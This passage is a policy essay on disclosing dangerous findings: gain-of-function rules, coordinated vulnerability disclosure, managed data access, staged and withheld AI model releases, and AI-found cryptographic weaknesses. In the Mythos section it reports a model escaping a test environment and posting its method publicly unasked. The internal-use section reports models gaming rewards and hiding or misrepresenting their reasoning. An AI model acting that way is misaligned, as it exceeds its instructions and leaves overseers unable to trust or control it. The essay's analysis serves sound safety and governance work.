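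It did not address larger problems. Ehrlich points out that, from early on, the work plainly belonged to the kinds of experiment that advisers had singled out for scrutiny in 2004 and 2007. If somebody had reviewed it at the funding stage, the researchers might have changed the design or planned how to communicate the results. By the time the board saw the work, it could only decide what to do about two finished manuscripts.

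In 2012 the board called for a way to give sensitive findings only to people who needed them. In its 2016 report, quoted by Evans and colleagues, the board described attempts to build one as "to date unsuccessful". Secrecy also hurt the review. Outsiders who hadn't read the papers criticised the board, some leaks were inaccurate, and members could not reply without breaking confidentiality.

The NIH also still had a conflict of interest. The director of the NIH institute that had funded the studies sat on the board without a vote. The NIH could choose board members, and in 2014 it dismissed the remaining original members while worries about this kind of research were growing.

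Ehrlich would replace the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget, and would limit what a funding agency could say about work it had paid for. Evans and colleagues also want independence from the funder. Under a test they borrow from American free speech law, an agency that wanted to suppress information would have to show that it had a compelling purpose, that the restriction was narrowly tailored to that purpose, and that no less restrictive measure would work. This test would help against officials who block too much. But neither proposal provides someone to hold the full version and decide who can read it, which is what was missing in 2012. The five should find such a person before they recommend releasing only part of their result.

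### From reviewing papers to stopping experiments

From 2012 the US government moved its attention from finished papers to proposed experiments. A policy issued that March required funding agencies to look for dual-use risks in research on any of 15 dangerous organisms and toxins. In 2013 the health department set conditions for funding further work like Fouchier's. One was that the altered virus could plausibly arise in nature, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Creating a virus that would never have appeared by itself adds a danger with little benefit. Another condition was that researchers expected to share the results widely, so the department should not fund an experiment if its findings would be too dangerous to publish.

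Accidents at government laboratories led to a funding pause in 2014, and new policies followed in 2017 and 2024. Epstein notes that the 2024 policy dropped the No Blue Sky principle.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaces these policies with a ban on federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful, helping it spread or evade vaccines and treatments, and recreating an extinct one. Creating mirror organisms also counts. Federal agencies also may not fund life-science research that involves countries, institutions or people listed as concerns.

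Research that only might produce such an outcome can still get funding. A committee of at least five people at the researcher's institution first weighs the risks and benefits. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The review body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names, which addresses some of the complaints about the NSABB. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work carries no such risk.

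The policy asks for much less on communicating results. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and any conditions their funder set. Journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure, and editors "could consider" examining risky papers more strictly. A funded project's safety plan may also include warning a publisher before submitting a paper. None of these provisions specifies who should decide whether to publish a dangerous result that a laboratory gets by surprise. The researchers must stop work as soon as they see that it may fall under the ban and tell the funding agency within 24 hours, but they would still have the result. If they fail to recognise and report such work, they can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

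The government's definition of serious harm to society "could include an information hazard". Reviewers may therefore refuse an experiment because of what an attacker would learn from its findings, even if the organism never left the laboratory. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves someone on the list of concerns, although a design made on a computer can also be an information hazard. The government says officials will monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

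The policy has no single starting date. Agencies have until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to create the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 (180 days) to set up their committees. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) expects the policy to take effect in mid-November. Projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused in the meantime, according to the agency's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

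The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officials would rather see the money go to safer facilities and better training. An infection-control consultant quoted by Infection Control Today asks what gap the new committee fills and who chooses its members. The society represents scientists who would lose funding, but its worry about breadth is reasonable. Much ordinary work on vaccines and drug resistance could involve one of the seven outcomes, so the ban's reach will depend heavily on how reviewers interpret "serious harm". The government exempts the development of essential medical products and tells reviewers to disregard outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely.

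The opposite complaint is that the ban covers too little. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and the government acknowledges that stopping such research everywhere would need a new law. The policy would very probably deny federal money to Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments, but someone with private money could still do them.

### Journals and preprint servers

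Editors often have the last chance to stop a paper. The WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a meeting it held on 30 September 2025 with major journal publishers, editors and one publisher of preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Participants compared their methods, which included asking authors to declare risks, calling in specialist reviewers and referring hard cases upwards. They use different definitions of dual-use research, many authors know little about it, and AI is making the risks harder to assess. The WHO calls for more consistent assessments, more expertise in new fields, and better handling of sensitive data and code.

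Participants also worried about other routes to publication. An author rejected by one journal can try another, so the most permissive outlet decides, just as the most optimistic holder does in the unilateralist's curse. If ten outlets each have an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a danger, an author who tries them all has a 65 per cent chance of getting the paper out. Stricter rules at the best journals will make little difference if preprint servers stay as they are.

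In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much worrying material is already on one such server, the biology site bioRxiv. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms from official lists of dangerous organisms and techniques, which left 2,361 preprints. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 kinds of risk, three times each. Of those 1,000, 232 averaged at least 3 on one or more kinds of risk.

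The model flagged 23 per cent of the papers it checked, all of which a keyword search had already picked out. If the other 1,361 papers from that search were similar, the model would flag about 550 preprints, or 1 per cent of the total. A few trained people could read these, roughly five a week, before the site posted them.

Nobody has checked how many of the 232 papers are dangerous. Many have legitimate aims in public health, and Sharma and colleagues say that a flag does not measure anyone's ability to misuse a paper. They did not have people check the scores on a large scale, and another AI model gave much lower scores to papers from the keyword search, averaging 0.19 where GPT-4.1 averaged 1.16. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs, and on none of the 17 kinds of risk were they consistent enough to meet the standard researchers normally require for firm conclusions. The preprint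 gives different names to the same numbered categories in different places, so its figures for each kind of risk are hard to use. The method also misses anything dangerous that appears only in the full text or is described in unexpected words. It might work as an inexpensive first filter if a person reviewed its results, but editors can't rely on it to decide which papers to refuse.

### When the government wants to use the secret

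Governments also use dangerous knowledge, and software flaws are the clearest example. An American agency that finds a flaw can tell the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep the flaw secret for spying, policing or war. Agencies decide through the *vulnerabilities equities process*, where "equities" means the competing interests that different parts of government have in a flaw. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017.

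Officials from about ten departments and agencies sit on the review board. Some, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency, may want to use the flaw. Others, such as the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, speak more for the people an attacker could harm. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a fix, and weighs this against the flaw's value as a weapon or a source of intelligence. If the members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If they decide to keep a flaw secret, they review it again each year.

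This is better than leaving the finder to decide alone, since it gives people with opposing interests a say in the decision. But the NSA, which finds and uses many of the flaws, also runs the board's secretariat. Software makers and hospitals have no seat on the board. The charter also lets agencies keep a flaw out of the process when an agreement with a foreign government or private company restricts what they may do with it.

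A wrong decision can do great harm. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for several years and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, the thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to shut down computers around the world, including many in English hospitals that had not installed the fix. An earlier form of the process existed while the agency was keeping the flaw secret.

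The yearly review suits a time when rediscovery was slow. If others find a flaw at a rate of 0.06 a year, as in the older RAND figures, an agency that waits a year runs about a 6 per cent risk that somebody else will find it before the next review. If AI tools raise the rate to two a year, the risk rises to 86 per cent.

Before the five tell a government, they should ask which agencies will see the result and whether any of them could keep the flaw from being fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic faced a government with the same mixed interests when they consulted it about cryptographic weaknesses in 2026. If a company can fix the flaw, telling that company first, or on the same day, keeps the repair from depending on an intelligence agency's vote.

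### Letting an outsider read the whole report

A group that must keep its evidence secret can still let an outsider check it. In 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Esvelt helped to found, reviewed an unredacted risk report from Anthropic, which set out the dangers the company saw in its AI models and how it was dealing with them. The public can't tell whether the passages missing from a redacted report support the company's conclusions or undermine them, but an outsider who has read the full text can tell them without revealing what those passages contain.

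How far to trust such a review depends on how readily the reviewer objects. Suppose a secret judgement has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the reviewer objects to 80 per cent of wrong judgements and 10 per cent of right ones, approval lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. If the reviewer objects to only 10 per cent of wrong judgements and 2 per cent of right ones, approval lowers it only to about 19 per cent, which hardly justifies the risk of telling another person. A reviewer whom the company chose, or who needs its permission to publish or hopes for more work from it, may become reluctant to object without meaning to.

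A reviewer who sees only the finished report may also miss what its writers left out. Five people can solve that problem more easily than a company can. They can choose a reviewer who has publicly disagreed with a client or employer, agree in writing on whom she may tell if she objects, and give her the raw results as well as their account of them. She should write down her estimate of the risk before she reads theirs.

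## Choosing the form and date of disclosure

The five researchers' second round of estimates showed that publishing the full method was too risky, but they could still tell the software's maker. Suppose a private warning would bring benefits worth 15, a little less than the 20 they hoped for from publication, and has a 3 per cent chance of leaking to someone who uses it to do harm, counted as a loss of 100. The warning's expected value is then 0.97 × 15 − 0.03 × 100, or about 11.6. If they had considered only whether to publish, they would have told no one and lost that expected benefit.

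In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) divide the choice into what to release, when, and to whom. A group can vary each separately. It might send everything to one company today and to everybody in three months, or publish its conclusions now and give the data only to approved laboratories. Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that AI researchers often stop short of full openness for practical or commercial reasons, and that few always publish a system that is ready to run.

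### The options compared

| Form | When it fits | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a few defenders | They can fix the problem without public help | A contact with the power to act, and a secure channel | They do nothing, or one of them leaks |
| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | One maker, or a few, could fix the flaw within months | Proof of the flaw, a date, and willingness to publish on it | The fix is late, or users don't install it |
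| Announcing the result without the method | People need to prepare or to stop something, and the method is hard to work out | A source that people will believe | The news starts a search, or nobody acts on it |
| Redaction | The danger lies in a detail that most readers don't need | Somebody to pass the detail to those who do need it | Readers fill the gap, or nobody can check the work |
| Managed access | Many legitimate users need the material | A custodian with money, clear rules and an appeals process | A user leaks it, or slow vetting shuts out people who need it |
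| Staged release | Harm from one step would show before the next | Someone watching for harm, with the power to stop | Others copy the work, or harm appears too late |
| Full publication | Defenders gain more than attackers, or attackers already have it | A defence that people can use | Attackers move first, and nobody can take it back |
| Indefinite internal use | Release would be dangerous, but the holders can use the result safely | Strong security and outside checks | Theft, accidents, or power that nobody outside can check |

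Telling a few defenders works best when one organisation runs the whole system and can repair it on its own machines. The public may then never need a paper. But the defenders may do nothing, and nobody else will know enough to complain. Full publication makes more sense when attackers are already using the flaw, or when the people who need to act are too numerous and scattered to reach privately.

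### Coordinated disclosure

In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and tells the public after a fix or a deadline. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) explains that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details. If the maker releases a fix in time, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users have time to install it.

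Finders set deadlines because the maker pays for the repair while its customers suffer the attacks. Without a deadline, a maker can put off the work for as long as the flaw stays secret, and the finder can't tell a slow repair from one that will never come. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that one maker's response time had improved by 40 per cent over seven years of reports on the same product, and that another had begun issuing security updates twice as regularly. The team was judging its own policy, and makers may have had other reasons to speed up. It had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and few makers would hurry if they could get more time just by asking.

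A good deadline is long enough for the repair but short enough that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. At the older RAND rate of 0.06 rediscoveries a year, a flaw kept secret for 90 days has a 1.5 per cent chance of being rediscovered. At two a year, which is more plausible for a flaw that a standard AI model can find, the chance is 39 per cent, and a 30-day deadline would cut it to 15 per cent.

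Some finders have moved in that direction. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a disclosure target of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a fix if that comes sooner. In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck had quoted the same policy as allowing 90 days.

Maintainers may not be able to work three times as fast, though. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12 per cent. Some of the reports were probably recent, so the final share should be higher. Still, a deadline mainly helps by putting pressure on a maker who could fix the flaw but would rather not. It does little for a volunteer who has more reports than time to deal with them, and publishing on the date would expose that volunteer's users to attack.

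Anthropic says it tries to send reports no faster than maintainers can absorb them, but flaws go unrepaired while they wait to be reported. VulnCheck complained in June that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. A finder with that many overdue flaws can either publish them and expose users, or hold them back and teach software makers to ignore the deadline.

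A report is easier to act on if the finder has done some of the maintainer's work. When Claude found a flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser, one Anthropic researcher confirmed it on a separate machine and two others checked it again. They then sent Mozilla a description and a proposed fix. By the time they had finished, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

The 30 days for installing a fix give less protection now that AI models can work out a flaw from its patch. Thirty days is also far too short for places like the technician's old hospital. The five could publish advice on protecting unpatched machines when the fix comes out, and withhold the method until most hospitals have installed the fix.

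### Announcing a result without the method

Since July 2025 Project Zero has also published a short notice about a week after each report. The notice gives the maker, the product and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, explains that many products contain parts made by other companies. A chip maker may fix its software months before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers. Phone makers can learn from the notice that a fix should be coming, and ask for it. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, reports sent to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

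Such a notice reveals more when the product is small. "Apple's image software" covers a great deal of code, but a small program's name could be almost as good a hint as the file names in the AISLE experiment.

Holders who announce a result without the method also have to persuade people who can't check it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a partial solution, a public ledger with a cryptographic hash for each finding. Until Anthropic reveals the details, a hash shows only that Anthropic has committed to some text, which might be wrong or trivial.

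### Redaction with a custodian: the Microsoft protein study

Redaction means publishing a result without the dangerous details. Somebody then has to decide who can have those details, and the plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed in 2012 because there was nobody to do this. Microsoft arranged for a custodian to do it before publishing a study of DNA screening in 2025.

Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began testing whether AI tools could redesign a toxic protein to get past this screening while keeping its structure. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that most of the redesigned versions might have done so. Because the experiment was a computer simulation, it showed a gap in the screening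 but not how many of the redesigned proteins would have been toxic.

The researchers treated the gap like a software flaw. For ten months they worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on a fix for the screening programs, and they published only after many companies had adopted it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some of the people they consulted wanted the paper to include everything so that other scientists could repeat the work and build on it, while some wanted to hold more back.

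They settled on *managed access*, which means giving sensitive material only to vetted users under conditions. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, and the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Applicants must give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, so a scientist who needs only a low-risk summary doesn't have to receive the software.

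The arrangement also allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment to run the programme indefinitely. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

Several things made this case easier than most. Fairly few companies make DNA to order, and they could update their software much as a browser maker does. Where companies used the fix, it protected people whether or not attackers learned of the problem. Many of the design tools were already open to anyone, so withholding the study's code could only slow an attacker. Microsoft's account doesn't include how many scientists have applied for the material or how long they waited. Without those figures, it is hard to judge whether the scheme works for people who want to check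 the results.

### Managed access for a whole field: Biosecurity Data Levels

The Microsoft arrangement covers the material from one study. In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments manage access to all new virus data that could help AI models design more dangerous viruses. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), details the framework's five levels.

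| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of who uses the data and limits on how fast |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Only for people with an accredited identity |
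| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Only after approval of the particular use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural ones | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

The level depends on how much the data would probably help an AI model gain a dangerous ability. The names resemble those of the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond, so harmless-looking measurements from a safe experiment could rank high if they linked changes in a virus to changes in how it spreads.

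At the top two levels, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*, where they send their programs to the data instead of downloading it and receive only results that have been checked. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. The custodian can cut off a user who breaks the rules, which would be impossible if the user had a copy. If 50 approved users each had a copy and a 99 per cent chance of keeping it safe, there would be a 39 per cent chance of at least one copy getting out. With 200 users, the chance would be 87 per cent.

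Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed date. Scientists could also appeal, partly because the US National Institutes of Health committees that now control access to human genetic data can take months and are hard to challenge.

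The evidence that data matters comes from two AI models for biology, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, its predictions improved. Leaving data out therefore achieves little if anyone can download it and add it later. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have the data but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced, according to Newsmax.

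Critics doubt that restricting data would do much. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts think design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede part of this. They put laboratory measurements of what a virus does on higher levels than its genetic sequence because they assume a model can't easily predict the measurements from the sequence. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, and if that ability became general, they would have to revise the levels. Their rules would also cover only new data, so data already online would stay there.

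Sharing pathogen data also saves lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines what would have happened if the levels had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and vaccine developers were using related data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that early research would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4. The proposal lifts restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to decide that this outbreak justified an exception before anyone knew how big it would be.

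The exception would be safer if it took effect without waiting for a panel. For example, restrictions on data about a new virus could lapse as soon as a health authority reported a cluster of unexplained cases, and a panel could then restore any it thought essential. Some dangerous data would get out, but vaccine development wouldn't have to wait for the panel to meet.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a similar framework proposed by the biosecurity group NTI|bio, in which access to a biological AI tool would depend on how risky the tool is.

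### Staged release: GPT-2

*Staged release* means releasing a system or result in steps and watching for harm between them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. It announced the model in February but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts how OpenAI released larger and larger versions from May, reported on the effects after six months, and released the full model in November. The harms it had feared didn't appear.

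Whittlestone and Ovadya report that prominent AI researchers criticised the decision, and that one of them, Zachary Lipton, suggested it was either futile or a way to create hype. The charge of futility is fairly convincing, since two students replicated the model within months. The engineer Chip Huyen also thought the work was too easy to copy for releasing it in stages to be useful, but saw some value in the precedent.

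A group can learn little from the absence of harm. GPT-2 may have been too weak to help propagandists, or people who wanted such a tool may have used the alternatives that appeared during the year. If OpenAI had released everything in February, the result might have been the same. A group learns more from a staged release if it says before each step what it would count as harm, where that harm would show up and how long it would take to appear. A group with a worrying virus method could not meet these conditions, because a year without harm would be weak evidence of what attackers may do in the next.

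For several years afterwards, AI companies mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them. In April 2026 Anthropic went back to withholding one.

### Limited release: Claude Mythos Preview

To justify holding back Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed at the time of the announcement.

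In a test on Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the company's previous best model produced two in several hundred attempts. Understanding AI adds that the test covered only one of the browser's layers of defence and that most of the working attacks used two flaws that Mozilla had since fixed.

The model could also cause damage by itself. When researchers asked an early version to try to escape from a closed test environment, it succeeded and then posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic said the final version misbehaved less often than earlier models, but its greater ability made the rare failures more serious.

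About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven were named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The rest built or maintained other important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It restricted the partners to security work.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for what followed. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic then let in about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic also scanned open-source code itself, using other Claude models as well. By November, only 12 per cent of the flaws reported from those scans were known to be fixed, so repair was evidently the slow part.

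Partners also had to keep their findings confidential at first. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman saying that the partners had asked for this and that the company later changed the agreements so that important information could spread. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* says that financial regulators had privately pressed for the change. A bank can't protect itself from a flaw that only another bank knows about, so a group that restricts a tool should decide who can learn of its findings separately from who can use it.

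#### Was the warning marketing?

The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected Anthropic's caution was justified this time. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* argues that the public saw only the successes. Security contractors had agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but Anthropic hadn't said how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. The security company AISLE also reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models.

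Anthropic had other reasons to hold back. Understanding AI notes that the company was short of computing power and that the model was expensive to run. Limited access also made it harder for competitors to learn from the model. None of this shows the danger was invented, since a company can have a commercial motive and a real worry at once.

Later evidence is more useful than guesses about motives. Within four months anyone could download GLM 5.3, which was almost as good at attacking browsers. The ability was therefore real and spread quickly. This supports giving defenders a head start, but also shows how short that head start was. The next such warning would be easier to believe if the company gave outside researchers the rate of false alarms along with the best examples.

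#### Who chose the beneficiaries?

Schneier on Security objects that a private company decided which parts of the world's infrastructure got help first. Starting with the makers of the most widely used software made sense, but hospitals, power plants and small banks often run specialised programs that no Glasswing partner makes. An attacker who knows such a program well could use a model like Mythos Preview against it. The essay calls for giving access to academics and to specialists such as those who secure medical devices.

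Trump and colleagues have the same worry about biology, where the relevant knowledge is scattered across universities, hospitals and public-health laboratories. They write that early access will start to look like "a scientific hierarchy" if only large firms and friendly governments get it. They would choose people by their role and competence, and include regions likely to suffer in an outbreak. A small group that holds dangerous knowledge can do something similar by listing the people an attack would hurt before listing the companies it knows. It may find that half of those people aren't protected by any company on its list.

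Anthropic planned to test its safeguards on a less risky model before making models like Mythos Preview widely available, and it later released models of this class to the public with safeguards. Such safeguards give ordinary users most of the benefits, whereas a closed programme gives them none. But they apply only to people using that company's service, so an attacker with a downloaded model of similar ability can ignore them.

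### Keeping a result for internal use

A company can also choose never to release a model and use it only internally. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. People at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models to the public and keep them for internal use. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

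Mills's sources say the models have become hard to control even in internal tests. Models learn by trial and error to earn rewards, and the more capable ones are better at earning them by cheating. Researchers used to rely on reading the reasoning a model wrote out before it acted, but some of the newest models reportedly show less of their reasoning or misrepresent it. Several employees said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

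An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how common these views are inside either company. But in Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that the debate is happening.

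Anthropic's point about internal models is right. Unlike a dangerous paper kept in a safe, an unreleased model in daily use can take actions that affect outsiders. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Thieves also have a strong reason to steal a model that nobody else can get.

Internal use also gives the holders an advantage that grows with time. A company could use a private model to do research or find flaws in other people's software while everyone else had weaker tools. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that less openness could give a few rich groups and nations too much control over AI. Understanding AI suggested in April 2026 that Anthropic might be starting to reserve its best models for itself. Keeping a model private would then serve both safety and the company's own interests, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which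 motive the company was acting on.

That doesn't justify releasing a model, because if it is as hard to control as Mills's sources say, release would let many more people cause accidents with it. But a company that keeps using such a model should accept outside inspection, just as it would if it wanted to sell the model. If the company can't control the model even internally, it has to stop using it.

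The five could do the equivalent by building a tool based on the flaw they found and selling security tests to hospitals without telling the maker about the flaw. They could truthfully say they had published nothing dangerous, but they would earn more the longer the flaw went unrepaired.

### Writing an expiry condition

Setting a review date doesn't guarantee that secrecy will end. Suppose a group reviews a secret every three months, and each time there is a 90 per cent chance that the members renew it because they are busy and nothing bad has happened. The chance that it is still secret after two years, or eight reviews, is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent. If secrecy instead lapses unless someone makes a good case for renewal, and there is a 50 per cent chance of that at each review, the figure falls to 0.5^8, or 0.4 per cent.

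Trump and colleagues call the period between discovering a dangerous ability and releasing it widely the "embargo window". They want developers to start it with a written account of what caused the concern, what evidence would allow release, who will examine that evidence and who has the authority to decide. The account should name the specific ability, since a restriction on "the new model" is harder to narrow or lift than one on a particular use. Outsiders should also be able to see that the window has closed, for example because an audit has finished or companies have updated their screening.

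Fixed periods alone don't always suit the work. An American executive order of June 2026 lets AI developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues think 30 days is a useful period for software but a poor measure of whether biologists are ready. A condition with no date can also fail, because the maker may never finish the fix.

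The five could use both, in a condition like this one:

> We will keep the method private until the maker has released a fix and 80 per cent of the hospitals on our list have installed it, or until 1 June, whichever comes first. We will publish by 1 June unless our outside reviewer agrees in writing to a single 60-day extension because of a new fact that we name.

Anyone who knows the terms can check whether the conditions have been met. They couldn't do that with "until it is safe" or "until the maker is satisfied", and the second would also let the party with the most to gain from delay decide when the secrecy ends. The five also need to agree in advance on what counts as a new fact. An attack on an unpatched hospital might count, but a request from the maker for more time shouldn't unless it comes with a working fix and a release date.

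Automatic publication is a sensible default for a flaw that somebody can repair, but it would be reckless for a method of making a dangerous virus that has no treatment. In that case, the material can stay secret after the expiry date, but the holders lose the power to renew the secrecy themselves. A new panel, with most of its members from outside the group, would then decide whether to extend the secrecy, move the material to managed access or publish part of it. If the panel hasn't met within 30 days, the custodian should tell the funder that the review is overdue.

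Someone also has to be around to carry out the condition. Students graduate, companies close and people lose passwords. Microsoft planned for this by setting up an endowment and providing for a successor to IBBIS. A small group can use two lawyers in different firms, each holding a sealed copy of the condition and the date to open it. Each lawyer also needs the names of the person who has the method and a backup contact, but not the method itself.

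## A worked case: the cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

In 2026 two competing AI companies faced the same decision as the five, with far more people at risk. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so careful programming can't remove them. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have not named any algorithm.

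They did say the replacement, *post-quantum cryptography*, is sound. This is a set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could solve certain problems far faster than ordinary machines. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer on the necessary scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its main standards for these methods in 2024, and organisations had begun moving to them, mostly slowly.

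### "Significant" but not "immediate"

The government had made the first announcement on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In their joint statement on the NSA website, the agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

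The same day, the NSA, acting alone, told operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to the new standards. In its notice, it called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

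They are compatible on a close reading. "Significant" describes how bad the threat is, and "immediate" describes when it arrives. The agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so there could still be a present danger to a few targets, or a general danger in a few years. The NSA's sentence also covered quantum computers, and was meant for people whose secrets may have to last for decades. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which doesn't rule out a present danger to an embassy.

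The agencies made their assessment in consultation with the companies, so these opinions aren't independent. The closest to a second opinion comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat.

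### What defenders needed to know

Defenders already had a fix. A bank follows the same steps to replace its encryption whether or not its engineers know how the old method fails, so it mainly needs a reason to hurry. Publishing the attack might have convinced doubters, but it would have done little else to speed up the work. In the exposure model, publication that doesn't speed up the fix is never worth it, so the companies' choice not to publish the attack looks right on this point.

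The warning seems to have made some people hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Eight large technology companies, including these two, publicly backed the government's call.

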